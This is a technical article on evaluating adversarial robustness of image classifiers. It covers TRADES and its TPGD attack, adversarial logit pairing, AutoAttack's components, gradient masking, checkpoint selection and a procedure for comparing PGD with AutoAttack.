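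Here $\mathcal R_\phi$ is the average of $\phi$ on clean inputs, stars mark the lowest achievable values, and $\psi$ is a non-decreasing function that depends on the choice of $\phi$. The theorem requires $\phi$ to be classification-calibrated, meaning that predicting the less likely class always gives a higher average loss than the lowest achievable one.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the last term can also be computed on unlabelled images, because it does not use the true label. Its value still depends on which way a perturbation moves the model's output, since $\phi$ falls as its argument grows. If the model classifies $x$ correctly, the perturbation that maximizes the term moves $x$ toward or across the decision boundary, and a perturbation that makes the model more confident lowers the penalty.

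A second theorem shows that the bound is nearly exact for some data distributions, but can be loose for others. Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on the handwritten digits 1 and 3, and its two sides differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the error, although they call the difference very small.

The bound also requires the true maximum of the penalty over all permitted perturbations. Training uses whatever perturbation an attack finds, and if the attack fails, the penalty is smaller than the bound requires. A low training loss then does not guarantee a low boundary error, so the theorem does not rule out gradient masking.

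### The loss for many classes

With more than two classes, the model returns a vector of probabilities $p(x)$. Zhang and colleagues replace $\phi$ with a multi-class loss and describe this extension as heuristic. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the weights minimise

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

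The coefficient $\beta$ equals $1/\lambda$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, $-\sum_j p_j\log q_j$, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. The clean prediction stays fixed during the attack, so both versions lead to the same perturbation. When the model's weights are updated, however, the cross-entropy version also pushes clean predictions towards higher confidence.

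Zhang and colleagues recommend values of $\beta$ between 1 and 10, and they use $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 6$ in their main experiments. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

The weight update can lower the penalty by moving the perturbed prediction toward the clean one or by moving the clean prediction toward the perturbed one. The second can work against the cross-entropy term. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2025) calls this a gradient conflict and reduces it by blocking the gradient through part of the comparison. A network that ignored its input would have zero penalty. In one of the paper's experiments, a plain penalty of this kind gave clean and perturbed images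 nearly identical internal features (a cosine similarity of 0.9985), but those features separated the classes relatively poorly.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence varies across papers and code, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ generally differs from $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Li and colleagues put the clean prediction first in their equation but the perturbed one first in their pseudocode. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed prediction first in its formula. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

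Part of the confusion comes from PyTorch's `KLDivLoss`, which takes $\log q$ as its first argument and $p$ as its second, and returns $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The attack library Torchattacks passes the perturbed prediction first and the clean one second, so it computes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean}\,\|\,\text{perturbed})$. The pseudocode of Li and colleagues probably uses the same convention, which would make it agree with their equation. In the formulas below, the clean prediction always comes first.

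### How TPGD works

TPGD, the attack inside TRADES training, searches for the perturbation that maximises the KL term. The program computes the clean prediction $p(x)$ once and holds it fixed. It then adds a little Gaussian noise to the image and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x^t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x^t)\big)\Big),\qquad x^0=x+0.001\,\xi,\quad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

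The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ works as in PGD. By default, Torchattacks uses the same budget, step size and number of steps as Li and colleagues. The library's function accepts labels for consistency with its other attacks but never uses them.

The noise is necessary because of the form of the gradient. If $q=p(x')$ is the prediction for the perturbed image and $z_j$ are its logits, then

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)=\sum_j\big(q_j-p_j\big)\,\nabla z_j(x').$$

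At the clean image $q=p$, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every term in its gradient is zero. Without noise, every step would add the sign of zero, and the attack would return the clean image. The cross-entropy gradient has the same formula, except that $p_j$ becomes 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It is usually not zero at the clean image, so PGD can start there.

The noise has a standard deviation of about a quarter of a colour level, while the random start of ordinary PGD can be anywhere in a 16-level interval. TPGD therefore always starts close to the clean image, and running it again would not sample the perturbation budget widely. The noise still strongly affects where the attack goes. Near the clean image, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic in the perturbation, so $\delta$ and $-\delta$ give almost the same value, and reversing the noise reverses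 the first step.

With two classes, TPGD's first step is approximately either an FGSM-style step that raises the cross-entropy loss or the exact opposite step, each with probability one half. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the wrong class's by a margin of 1, giving the true class a probability of 0.73, and the attacker can change this margin linearly by up to 2 in either direction. If the noise slightly lowers the margin, TPGD keeps lowering it until the true class's probability is 0.27 and the model misclassifies the input. If the noise slightly raises the margin, TPGD keeps raising it until the probability is 0.95. The KL divergence is 0.46 at the misclassified endpoint and only 0.27 at the other, so TPGD misses the maximum from half of its starts, whereas a label-based attack moves toward the error from every start. TPGD fails this way even though the model is linear and has no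 gradient masking.

TPGD is still useful for training. It draws fresh noise each time an image comes up, so over many epochs the model is also trained on perturbations in the harmful direction.

### When the largest divergence is harmless

With three classes, even a perfect search for the perturbation that maximizes KL divergence can find one that the model still classifies correctly. In a hypothetical example, the clean prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with the true class first, and two perturbations lie within the budget.

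| Prediction | KL divergence from the clean prediction | Cross-entropy on the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 | 0.69 |
| More confident: (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Wrong: (0.35, 0.45, 0.2) | 0.06 | 1.05 |

An attack that maximises KL would return (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), because its divergence is about nine times that of the move that flips the label. An attack that maximises cross-entropy on the true label would return the wrong prediction. Swapping the KL arguments changes the divergences to 0.37 and 0.06 but not their order.

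The two-class penalty in the theorem does not have this problem for a correctly classified input, because it falls as the model becomes more confident. The heuristic extension introduces the problem by using the KL divergence, which measures change in any direction.

It matters less when the clean prediction is already confident. Moving from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) gives a divergence of 0.03, while moving to the wrong prediction in the table gives 0.94, so TPGD and a label-based attack agree. Uncertain clean predictions are probably common on CIFAR-100, where the models of Li and colleagues classify only about 54% of clean images correctly. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attack on a real network can make both kinds of move.

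### The rise and fall of logit pairing

In March 2018, ten months before the TRADES paper, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed another way to pull clean and perturbed outputs together. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) runs a label-based attack on each training image and minimises

$$J+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m L\big(z(x_i),z(\tilde x_i)\big),$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy on both clean and adversarial images, $m$ is the number of images in the batch, $z$ stands for the logits, $\tilde x_i$ is the adversarial version of $x_i$ and $L$ is an $\ell_2$ loss. The reasoning was that ordinary adversarial training gives both images the same label but no information that they belong together more closely than any two images of that class.

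The main result was on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for ALP under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and PGD images and 1.5% for the best earlier method. The attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker tries to make the model output one particular wrong class. Such attacks are easier to resist than those that succeed with any wrong class.

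Their strongest attacks used at most ten steps of 2/255, which is too few for some pixel values to cross the 32-level interval that the perturbation budget allows.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that came with the official code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6% under targeted attack and 0.1% under untargeted attack, and the targeted attack produced the chosen class on 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The published 27.9% and the 0.6% therefore come from different networks, and the drop may not be due to the attack alone.

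Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than for an undefended network, and attacks needed more steps to converge. Much of the original failure came from stopping the attacks too early, since they did converge when given more steps.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) covered more methods and datasets in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They included two methods related to ALP, also proposed by Kannan and colleagues, that need less compute and use no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two random training images, usually from different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy under a default PGD attack and under the strongest attack they ran. The budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 elsewhere. The strongest attack used 200 large steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST,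 and 400 steps and 100 restarts on the other two datasets.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Clean cross-entropy with ALP | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| PGD-AT | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| PGD-AT with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

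Clean pairing and squeezing provided almost no robustness. On MNIST, an attack with more and larger steps lowered the accuracy of clean pairing to 29.1%, and restarts removed nearly all of the remaining accuracy, so weaker attacks had failed because of masking as well as too few steps. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, still left 44.8% accuracy, so an attack can fail to expose masking even if it doesn't use the model's gradients.

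The results for ALP are mixed. Adding it to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 seemed to raise accuracy by three points under the default attack, but the gain disappeared under the strong one. ALP combined with only clean cross-entropy was slightly more accurate than PGD-AT on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its accuracy collapsed on Tiny ImageNet. The accuracy of a Tiny ImageNet model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%, with both figures measured on the same network. However, training on Tiny ImageNet used targeted attacks, which Mosbach and colleagues found to work less well than untargeted ones, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the collapse.

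### How far the analogy holds

TRADES and ALP both penalise a difference between the model's outputs for a clean image and a perturbed copy. In both, the attack depends on the weights, so training can lower the penalty by making the attack fail, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. PGD-AT has the same loophole. Engstrom and colleagues objected that ALP trains partly on the loss for clean images, whereas the robust optimisation of Mądry and colleagues uses only the worst-case loss. The objection applies even more to TRADES, which has no cross-entropy term for perturbed images. The closest match to TRADES among the models of Mosbach and colleagues is therefore ALP with clean cross-entropy.

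The losses differ in what they compare and in how they find the perturbation.

| | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on | clean and adversarial images | clean images |
| Penalty | $\ell_2$ loss on logits | KL divergence between probabilities |
| Training attack maximises | success against a label | the penalty itself |

Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but the $\ell_2$ distance between them is 8.7. ALP therefore penalises changes that cannot affect the prediction. Zhang and colleagues stress that their penalty should be classification-calibrated, unlike the $\ell_2$ loss in ALP. This is a theoretical advantage in the two-class case, but the guarantee assumes a perfect attack, so it does not cover whether training can make the attack fail.

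The choice of training attack weakens the analogy. ALP uses a label-based attack. When Li and colleagues replaced TPGD in TRADES with one, the large overestimation disappeared, even though TRADES still paired clean and perturbed predictions. If TPGD is responsible, the weakness of TRADES comes from a feature that ALP does not have.

The two methods also perform very differently under strong attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 model, a WideResNet-34-10, with $\beta=6$ and a perturbation budget of 0.031. The project's public repository lists the model's results under attacks from several groups.

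| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| Strongest attack listed | 52.92% |

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is about 3.5 points. Running PGD for fifty times as many steps closes only 0.18 points of it, so too few steps is not the main cause. Five entries submitted by outside groups between 2019 and 2020 reach between 52.92% and 53.07%. Their agreement suggests, but does not prove, that the true value is not far below. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on more than 50 published models, 13 of which scored over ten points below the accuracy reported in their papers.

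Li and colleagues ask whether the pairing in TRADES really improves robustness, and for this model it clearly does. Undefended networks on CIFAR-10 fall to 0% accuracy at a similar perturbation budget, and the KL penalty is the only part of the TRADES loss that involves perturbed images. Researchers continue to build on this penalty. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* reworks it and reports a new best result on RobustBench.

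The MNIST model in the same repository gives some reason for caution, because its accuracy is 95.60% under 1,000-step PGD but 92.58% under Square Attack. At least 3% of the test images therefore have adversarial examples that the long PGD run missed. This gap is far smaller than the eight-point difference that Li and colleagues use to identify unstable runs. It is also not unique to TRADES, since the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues lost about four points on MNIST when they added restarts and more steps.

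## The gap between PGD accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy

The PGD–AutoAttack gap is a model's accuracy under PGD minus its accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points. It is about 3.5 points for the CIFAR-10 model that Zhang and colleagues released, and 18.3 points for one of the CIFAR-100 models that Li and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss. AutoAttack can lower accuracy further than PGD because it uses a better search, a better loss or an attack that needs no gradients. A gap caused by the gradient-free attack is much clearer evidence of gradient masking than one caused by a better search or loss, so the size of the gap means little unless one knows which attack produced it.

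### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. They wrote two improved versions of PGD, added two existing attacks of a different kind, and chose every setting in advance so evaluators don't have to tune anything.

APGD-CE still maximises cross-entropy but adjusts its step size as it runs. The initial step size is twice the perturbation budget, enough to move a pixel value from one end of the permitted interval to the other. Each move also includes a share of the previous one (momentum). In a 100-step run, the attack checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last check. After each halving, the search resumes from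 the best point found so far.

In the earlier one-dimensional example of masking, PGD with steps of 2 moved back and forth between 0 and 2 forever. APGD-CE would start with a step of 16, which the projection cuts to 8. The loss there is 0.8, above the error threshold of 0.69, so the attack succeeds on the first step.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same number of steps for every attack. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced accuracy more than the best PGD version did on 32 models. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and on those models PGD worked best with a fixed step size of twice the perturbation budget.

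Cross-entropy has another weakness, which changing the step size doesn't fix. Its gradient shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and multiplying all logits by a constant pushes that probability towards 1 without changing any prediction. If the true class has a logit of 2 and the other two classes have logits of 1 and 0, the wrong classes have a total probability of 0.33. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces this to 0.00005. A still larger multiplier makes the gradient round to zero, and the attack stops moving. This happened with one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, which kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE but 40.22% under AutoAttack.

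APGD-DLR avoids the problem by maximising the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The ratio is positive only if the prediction is wrong. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 it equals −0.5, and multiplying them by 10 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which replaces the largest wrong logit with that of one chosen class and slightly changes the denominator. It runs 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but on CIFAR-100 they are only nine of 99.

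FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves towards it, again for nine target classes. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it can work where the gradient of a loss has vanished.

Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, so a misleading gradient cannot affect it. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square patch and keeps the change if the output moves closer to an error, repeating this for up to 5,000 queries per image.

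AutoAttack combines the four by a worst-case rule. If $\delta_{A,i}$ is the perturbation that attack $A$ finds for image $i$, then

$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\prod_{A}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_i+\delta_{A,i})=y_i\big].$$

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks, so AutoAttack accuracy is never higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. It is lower whenever another attack breaks images that the strongest one misses.

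### How far published scores fell

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. Eight of the 13 large drops mentioned earlier exceeded 30 points. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. A sufficiently thorough PGD evaluation can match AutoAttack, but it needs far more computation.

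Their results for individual attacks are more useful for diagnosis than the totals. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for five models. The last model replaces the usual activation function with a "k-winners-take-all" rule, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR (targeted) | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
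| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

PGD-AT and TRADES show the usual pattern. Each model's accuracy varies by no more than about two points across the gradient attacks, and Square is clearly weaker than any of them.

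The accuracy of Sensible adversarial training is 22 points higher under APGD-CE than under AutoAttack. The targeted gradient attack lowers accuracy almost to the AutoAttack figure, while Square, which uses no gradients, is the weakest attack on this model. The model's gradients are therefore useful to an attacker, and the gap comes mainly from the cross-entropy loss that APGD-CE maximises.

Feature scattering is less clear, because Square lowers accuracy five points further than APGD-CE, but targeted APGD-DLR lowers it 22 points further than Square. The change of loss explains only part of this. Untargeted APGD-DLR with five restarts left 48.96% accuracy, and targeting one class at a time lowered it by almost another 12 points.

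On the k-winners-take-all model, accuracy under Square is 12 points lower than under the strongest gradient attack, and FAB does not reduce accuracy from its clean value of 79.28%. None of the losses used by the three gradient attacks makes up for this model's misleading gradients.

On the nine MNIST models in the study, Square did at least as well as every other attack. Accuracy for PGD-AT was 88.56% under Square and 90.57% under APGD-CE. A lead of a point or two for Square is therefore normal on MNIST but would be unusual on CIFAR-10.

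### Two TRADES runs that differ only in their seed

In most of their experiments, Li and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with $\beta=3$, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. They compare two runs with these default settings that differ only in the random seed, which determines, for example, the initial weights and the order of the images.

| | Regular run | Unstable run |
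|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |
| PGD–AutoAttack gap | 4.1 points | 18.3 points |

The unstable run has higher clean and PGD-10 accuracy than the regular run, but about half the regular run's accuracy under AutoAttack.

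In the regular run, replacing PGD-10 with APGD-CE lowers accuracy by only half a point, while replacing it with APGD-DLR lowers accuracy by 3.1 points. Most of the gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy therefore comes from the targeted loss, as it does for ordinary models on CIFAR-10.

In the unstable run, APGD-CE alone lowers accuracy by 9.5 points, about half of the gap. It maximises the same loss as PGD-10, so the improvement must come from its search, which takes ten times as many steps and starts with much longer ones. PGD-10 is therefore unusually weak against this model, and a better gradient attack would have revealed much of the overestimate.

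Square accounts for another 7.1 points, and combining the attacks accounts for the last 1.7. This split depends on the order of counting. If Square is counted first, it accounts for 16.6 of the 18.3 points, which is why Li and colleagues call it the main contributor. Their description is also correct, but it gives the impression that gradient attacks do little against the model.

The better evidence for masking is that all three gradient attacks leave accuracy at about 19%, although they use different objectives and between 100 and 900 steps per image. Square lowers accuracy almost seven points further than the best of them. Among the five CIFAR-10 models above, only k-winners-take-all shows the same pattern.

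Li and colleagues classify a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeds its Square accuracy by at least eight points. The difference is 16.6 points in the unstable run and 0.2 in the regular one. The threshold only makes sense with a weak attack such as PGD-10. If APGD-CE replaced PGD-10, the difference in the unstable run would be 7.1 points, and the run would not be classified as unstable.

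Other runs showed the same pattern. Across the seeds tested at the default configuration, the gap averaged 4.3 points for regular runs (spread 0.3) and 14.7 points for unstable ones (spread 4.6).

### Reading the gap

AutoAttack accuracy is ordinarily three to six points lower than PGD accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports baselines for a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 the gap is 4.8 points for PGD-AT and 4.6 for TRADES, and on CIFAR-100 it is 3.9 and 4.4. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gap for TRADES is 5.9 points. These gaps arise mostly because AutoAttack combines several attacks, including targeted ones, while the PGD evaluation uses a single untargeted attack.

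If the gap is much larger and Square beats PGD by a wide margin, masking is the likely explanation. The evaluator should still run a longer gradient attack, because Square can also beat PGD-10 when PGD-10 has too few steps. If APGD-CE catches up with Square, PGD's search was the problem. If only targeted APGD-DLR catches up, as with feature scattering, PGD's loss was also a problem. Neither attack catches up with Square on the unstable TRADES model.

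If the gap is large but Square does not beat PGD, this suggests a poor attack loss, as in sensible adversarial training. Masking is still possible, because Square is a random search with a limited number of queries and can also fail on a masked model, as SPSA did on the masked MNIST model of Mosbach and colleagues.

The main proposal of Gonçalves and colleagues, a small module called A3 that rescales a network's internal activations, is a harder case. Adding it to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 raises accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but AutoAttack accuracy only from 44.28% to 47.28%, so the gap grows from 4.8 to 11.4 points. The C&W attack, which maximises a difference between logits, lowers accuracy to 52.33%, so changing the loss closes more than half of the gap.

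In another experiment, they switched the module off at test time without retraining the network. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 7.1 points to 51.56%, whereas AutoAttack accuracy fell by only 0.6 points to 46.72%. At test time, therefore, the module mostly makes PGD less effective. It still seems to help during training, because even with the module off, the network's AutoAttack accuracy is 2.4 points higher than the baseline's. A separate accuracy for Square would help determine whether the remaining gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy comes from masking or from a problem with the loss.

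A small gap doesn't prove that a model is robust, because PGD and AutoAttack can miss the same adversarial examples. The randomised model of Habibi and colleagues has 76.10% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over random draws. Accuracy is higher under Square (81.81%), which doesn't use gradients, as one would expect if the model's gradients were useful. But accuracy fell to 70.59% on adversarial images made by running PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, about six points lower than under the attacks that used the randomised model's own weights. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce accuracy further.

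### Limits of AutoAttack and stronger attacks

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Its main advantage is that nobody has to adapt it to the model. This is also its main limitation, because it can miss a weakness that a short look at the architecture would reveal, as it did with the MeanSparse model. Generic improvements, such as the margin decomposition of Ma and colleagues, have lowered measured robustness much less than adapting the attack to the model.

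AutoAttack was therefore close to the best known result for most of the adversarially trained models that people have examined closely. It may be less accurate for models with masked gradients, because three of its four attacks rely on gradients, and APGD did worse than simple PGD with very large steps on several such models. The 10.42% measured for the unstable TRADES run may still be too high.

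Other researchers have tried to get more out of the same amount of computation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an automatic search to choose and combine attacks from AutoAttack's components. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds ensembles of minimum-norm attacks and considers budgets from 4,000 to 12,000 queries. Like FAB, these attacks look for the smallest successful perturbation. They yield a distance for each image, so one run gives an accuracy for every perturbation budget.

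Evaluators with less computing power run reduced versions of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and reduces the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, among other cuts. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. In the unstable TRADES run, leaving out FAB would probably also do little harm, because the other two gradient attacks reach almost the same accuracy, but leaving out Square would hide much of the gradient masking.

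Screening before the full evaluation can also save time, but the threshold matters. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, uses a white-box/black-box discrepancy of 0.15 as one of its warning signs. If this means 15 points of accuracy, the unstable run would only just exceed it with PGD-10 as the white-box attack. With a stronger attack, such as the framework's default 100-step PGD, the discrepancy could easily be too small to trigger a warning.

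Despite this, AutoAttack remains the common standard. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, takes its robustness figures from RobustBench's AutoAttack results, including those for 98 CIFAR-10 models.

### Why checkpoint selection favours masked epochs

Researchers still use PGD-10 for routine measurements. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracy but uses PGD-10 to compare robustness on training and test images, describing it as standard and computationally stable. Using PGD-10 for comparisons is reasonable when it overestimates every model's robustness by about the same amount. But if the overestimate varies from epoch to epoch, choosing the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy also favors checkpoints with large overestimates.

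The overestimate varied considerably across the runs of Li and colleagues. The chosen checkpoints had an average PGD-10 accuracy of 24.40% in regular runs, with a spread of only 0.06 points between seeds, and 27.63% in unstable runs. A single epoch with gradient masking at that level would have a higher PGD-10 accuracy than the other 199 epochs, even if none of those were masked.

In the run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the first signs of instability appeared at epoch 102 of 200. The program had already passed through 101 earlier checkpoints, some of which were probably more robust than the one it kept. PGD-10 accuracy changed only slightly when masking began, so it did not clearly reveal the problem. They therefore propose not saving any checkpoint on which the validation attack converges poorly, according to a measure called FOSC.

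The same bias affects the choice between seeds. A researcher who trained both models compared above and published the one with the higher PGD-10 accuracy would publish the unstable one. Running more seeds would make publishing a masked model more likely, since a single masked run would be selected over the others.

Checkpoint selection also affects which runs count as unstable. Li and colleagues apply the eight-point criterion to the selected checkpoint, so a run counts as unstable if that checkpoint comes from an epoch with gradient masking, regardless of the other epochs. A different selection rule could give a different number of unstable runs from the same training.

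### Sampling error and the choice of images

An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For the unstable run's PGD-10 accuracy of 28.72%, this is about 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images and 1.4 points on 1,000 images. Small evaluations are common in this field. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. Sampling error cannot explain an 18-point gap at either size, but it can make a four-point gap hard to distinguish from an eight-point gap.

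Li and colleagues describe the discrepancy as the difference between PGD-10 accuracy on validation images and AutoAttack accuracy on test images. Because the images differ, this difference includes sampling error from both sets. The validation score is also likely to be slightly inflated because it was selected as the best over 200 epochs, while the test score was not selected this way.

Running both attacks on the same images removes most of this noise, because an unusually easy set of images raises both accuracies. Let $b$ be the share of images that survive PGD but not AutoAttack, and $c$ the share that survive AutoAttack but not PGD. The gap is $b-c$, and its standard error is

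$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Usually $c$ is close to zero, because AutoAttack rarely misses an image that PGD breaks. For the regular run, with a gap of 4.1 points on 1,000 images, the standard error is then 0.6 points, and a 95% interval for the gap would run from 2.9 to 5.4 points. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each attack, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the interval would run from 0.5 to 7.8 points, which nearly reaches the eight-point mark. Separate sets would need almost nine times as many images to reach the same precision as the shared set.

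These errors account only for the choice of images, not for variation between seeds, which can matter far more for TRADES.

### A procedure for comparing the two attacks

Square is the most useful single addition to PGD-10, and running it on a subset of images limits the compute it needs. If 287 of 1,000 images survive PGD-10, as in the unstable run, Square needs at most 287 × 5,000, or about 1.4 million, forward passes. A training epoch with a ten-step attack needs about 500,000 gradient computations, each of which takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes. One check therefore takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, so it is practical for a handful of checkpoints but not for all 200.

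1. During training, save a checkpoint every ten epochs in addition to the few with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. If the highest-scoring ones turn out to be masked, healthier ones will still exist.
2. Pick 1,000 validation images at random and use the same ones for every checkpoint. Run PGD-10 on them, note its step size and record which images survive.
3. For the cheap check, run Square with 5,000 queries on the survivors and count how many it breaks. In the regular run of Li and colleagues, the whole of AutoAttack broke only about 4% of all images beyond those that PGD-10 broke. In the unstable run, Square alone broke at least 16.6%. A result above 8% is good reason to suspect masking.
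4. Run APGD-CE for 100 steps on the same survivors. If it breaks nearly all the images that Square breaks, PGD-10 was too weak a search. If it leaves many of them standing, masking is more likely.
5. Keep the checkpoint on which the most images survive all three attacks. If all the saved checkpoints fail the cheap check, train again with another seed or other settings.
6. Run PGD-10 and the full AutoAttack on the same test images, preferably all 10,000. Report the gap with its standard error, and report the accuracy under each of the four attacks, which requires running each attack on every image.
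7. If the gap exceeds about six points, find out which attack closes it. Targeted APGD-DLR or FAB points to the loss, and Square points to masking if it beats all the gradient attacks.
8. If the gap is small but the model is unexpectedly robust or contains an unusual component, add a transfer attack from an independently trained network and an attack adapted to that component.

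## Training conditions that make overestimation more likely

Two TRADES runs that differ only in their seed can end up with gaps of 4 and 18 points, but the likelihood of a large gap also varies with the training settings. Li and colleagues count how many runs at each setting are unstable under their eight-point criterion, which compares PGD-10 with Square. They combine three values of β (1, 3 and 6) with three batch sizes (128, 256 and 512), with three learning rates (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and with three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet). Instability was more common with a lower β, smaller batches, a larger learning rate and more classes. These are associations in small samples, and some are much better supported than others.

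### What ten runs can show

The batch-size sweep has the clearest result. The table gives the counts for β = 3 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, with an exact 95% confidence interval for the share that would be unstable across very many runs.

| Batch size | Unstable runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 256 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 512 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

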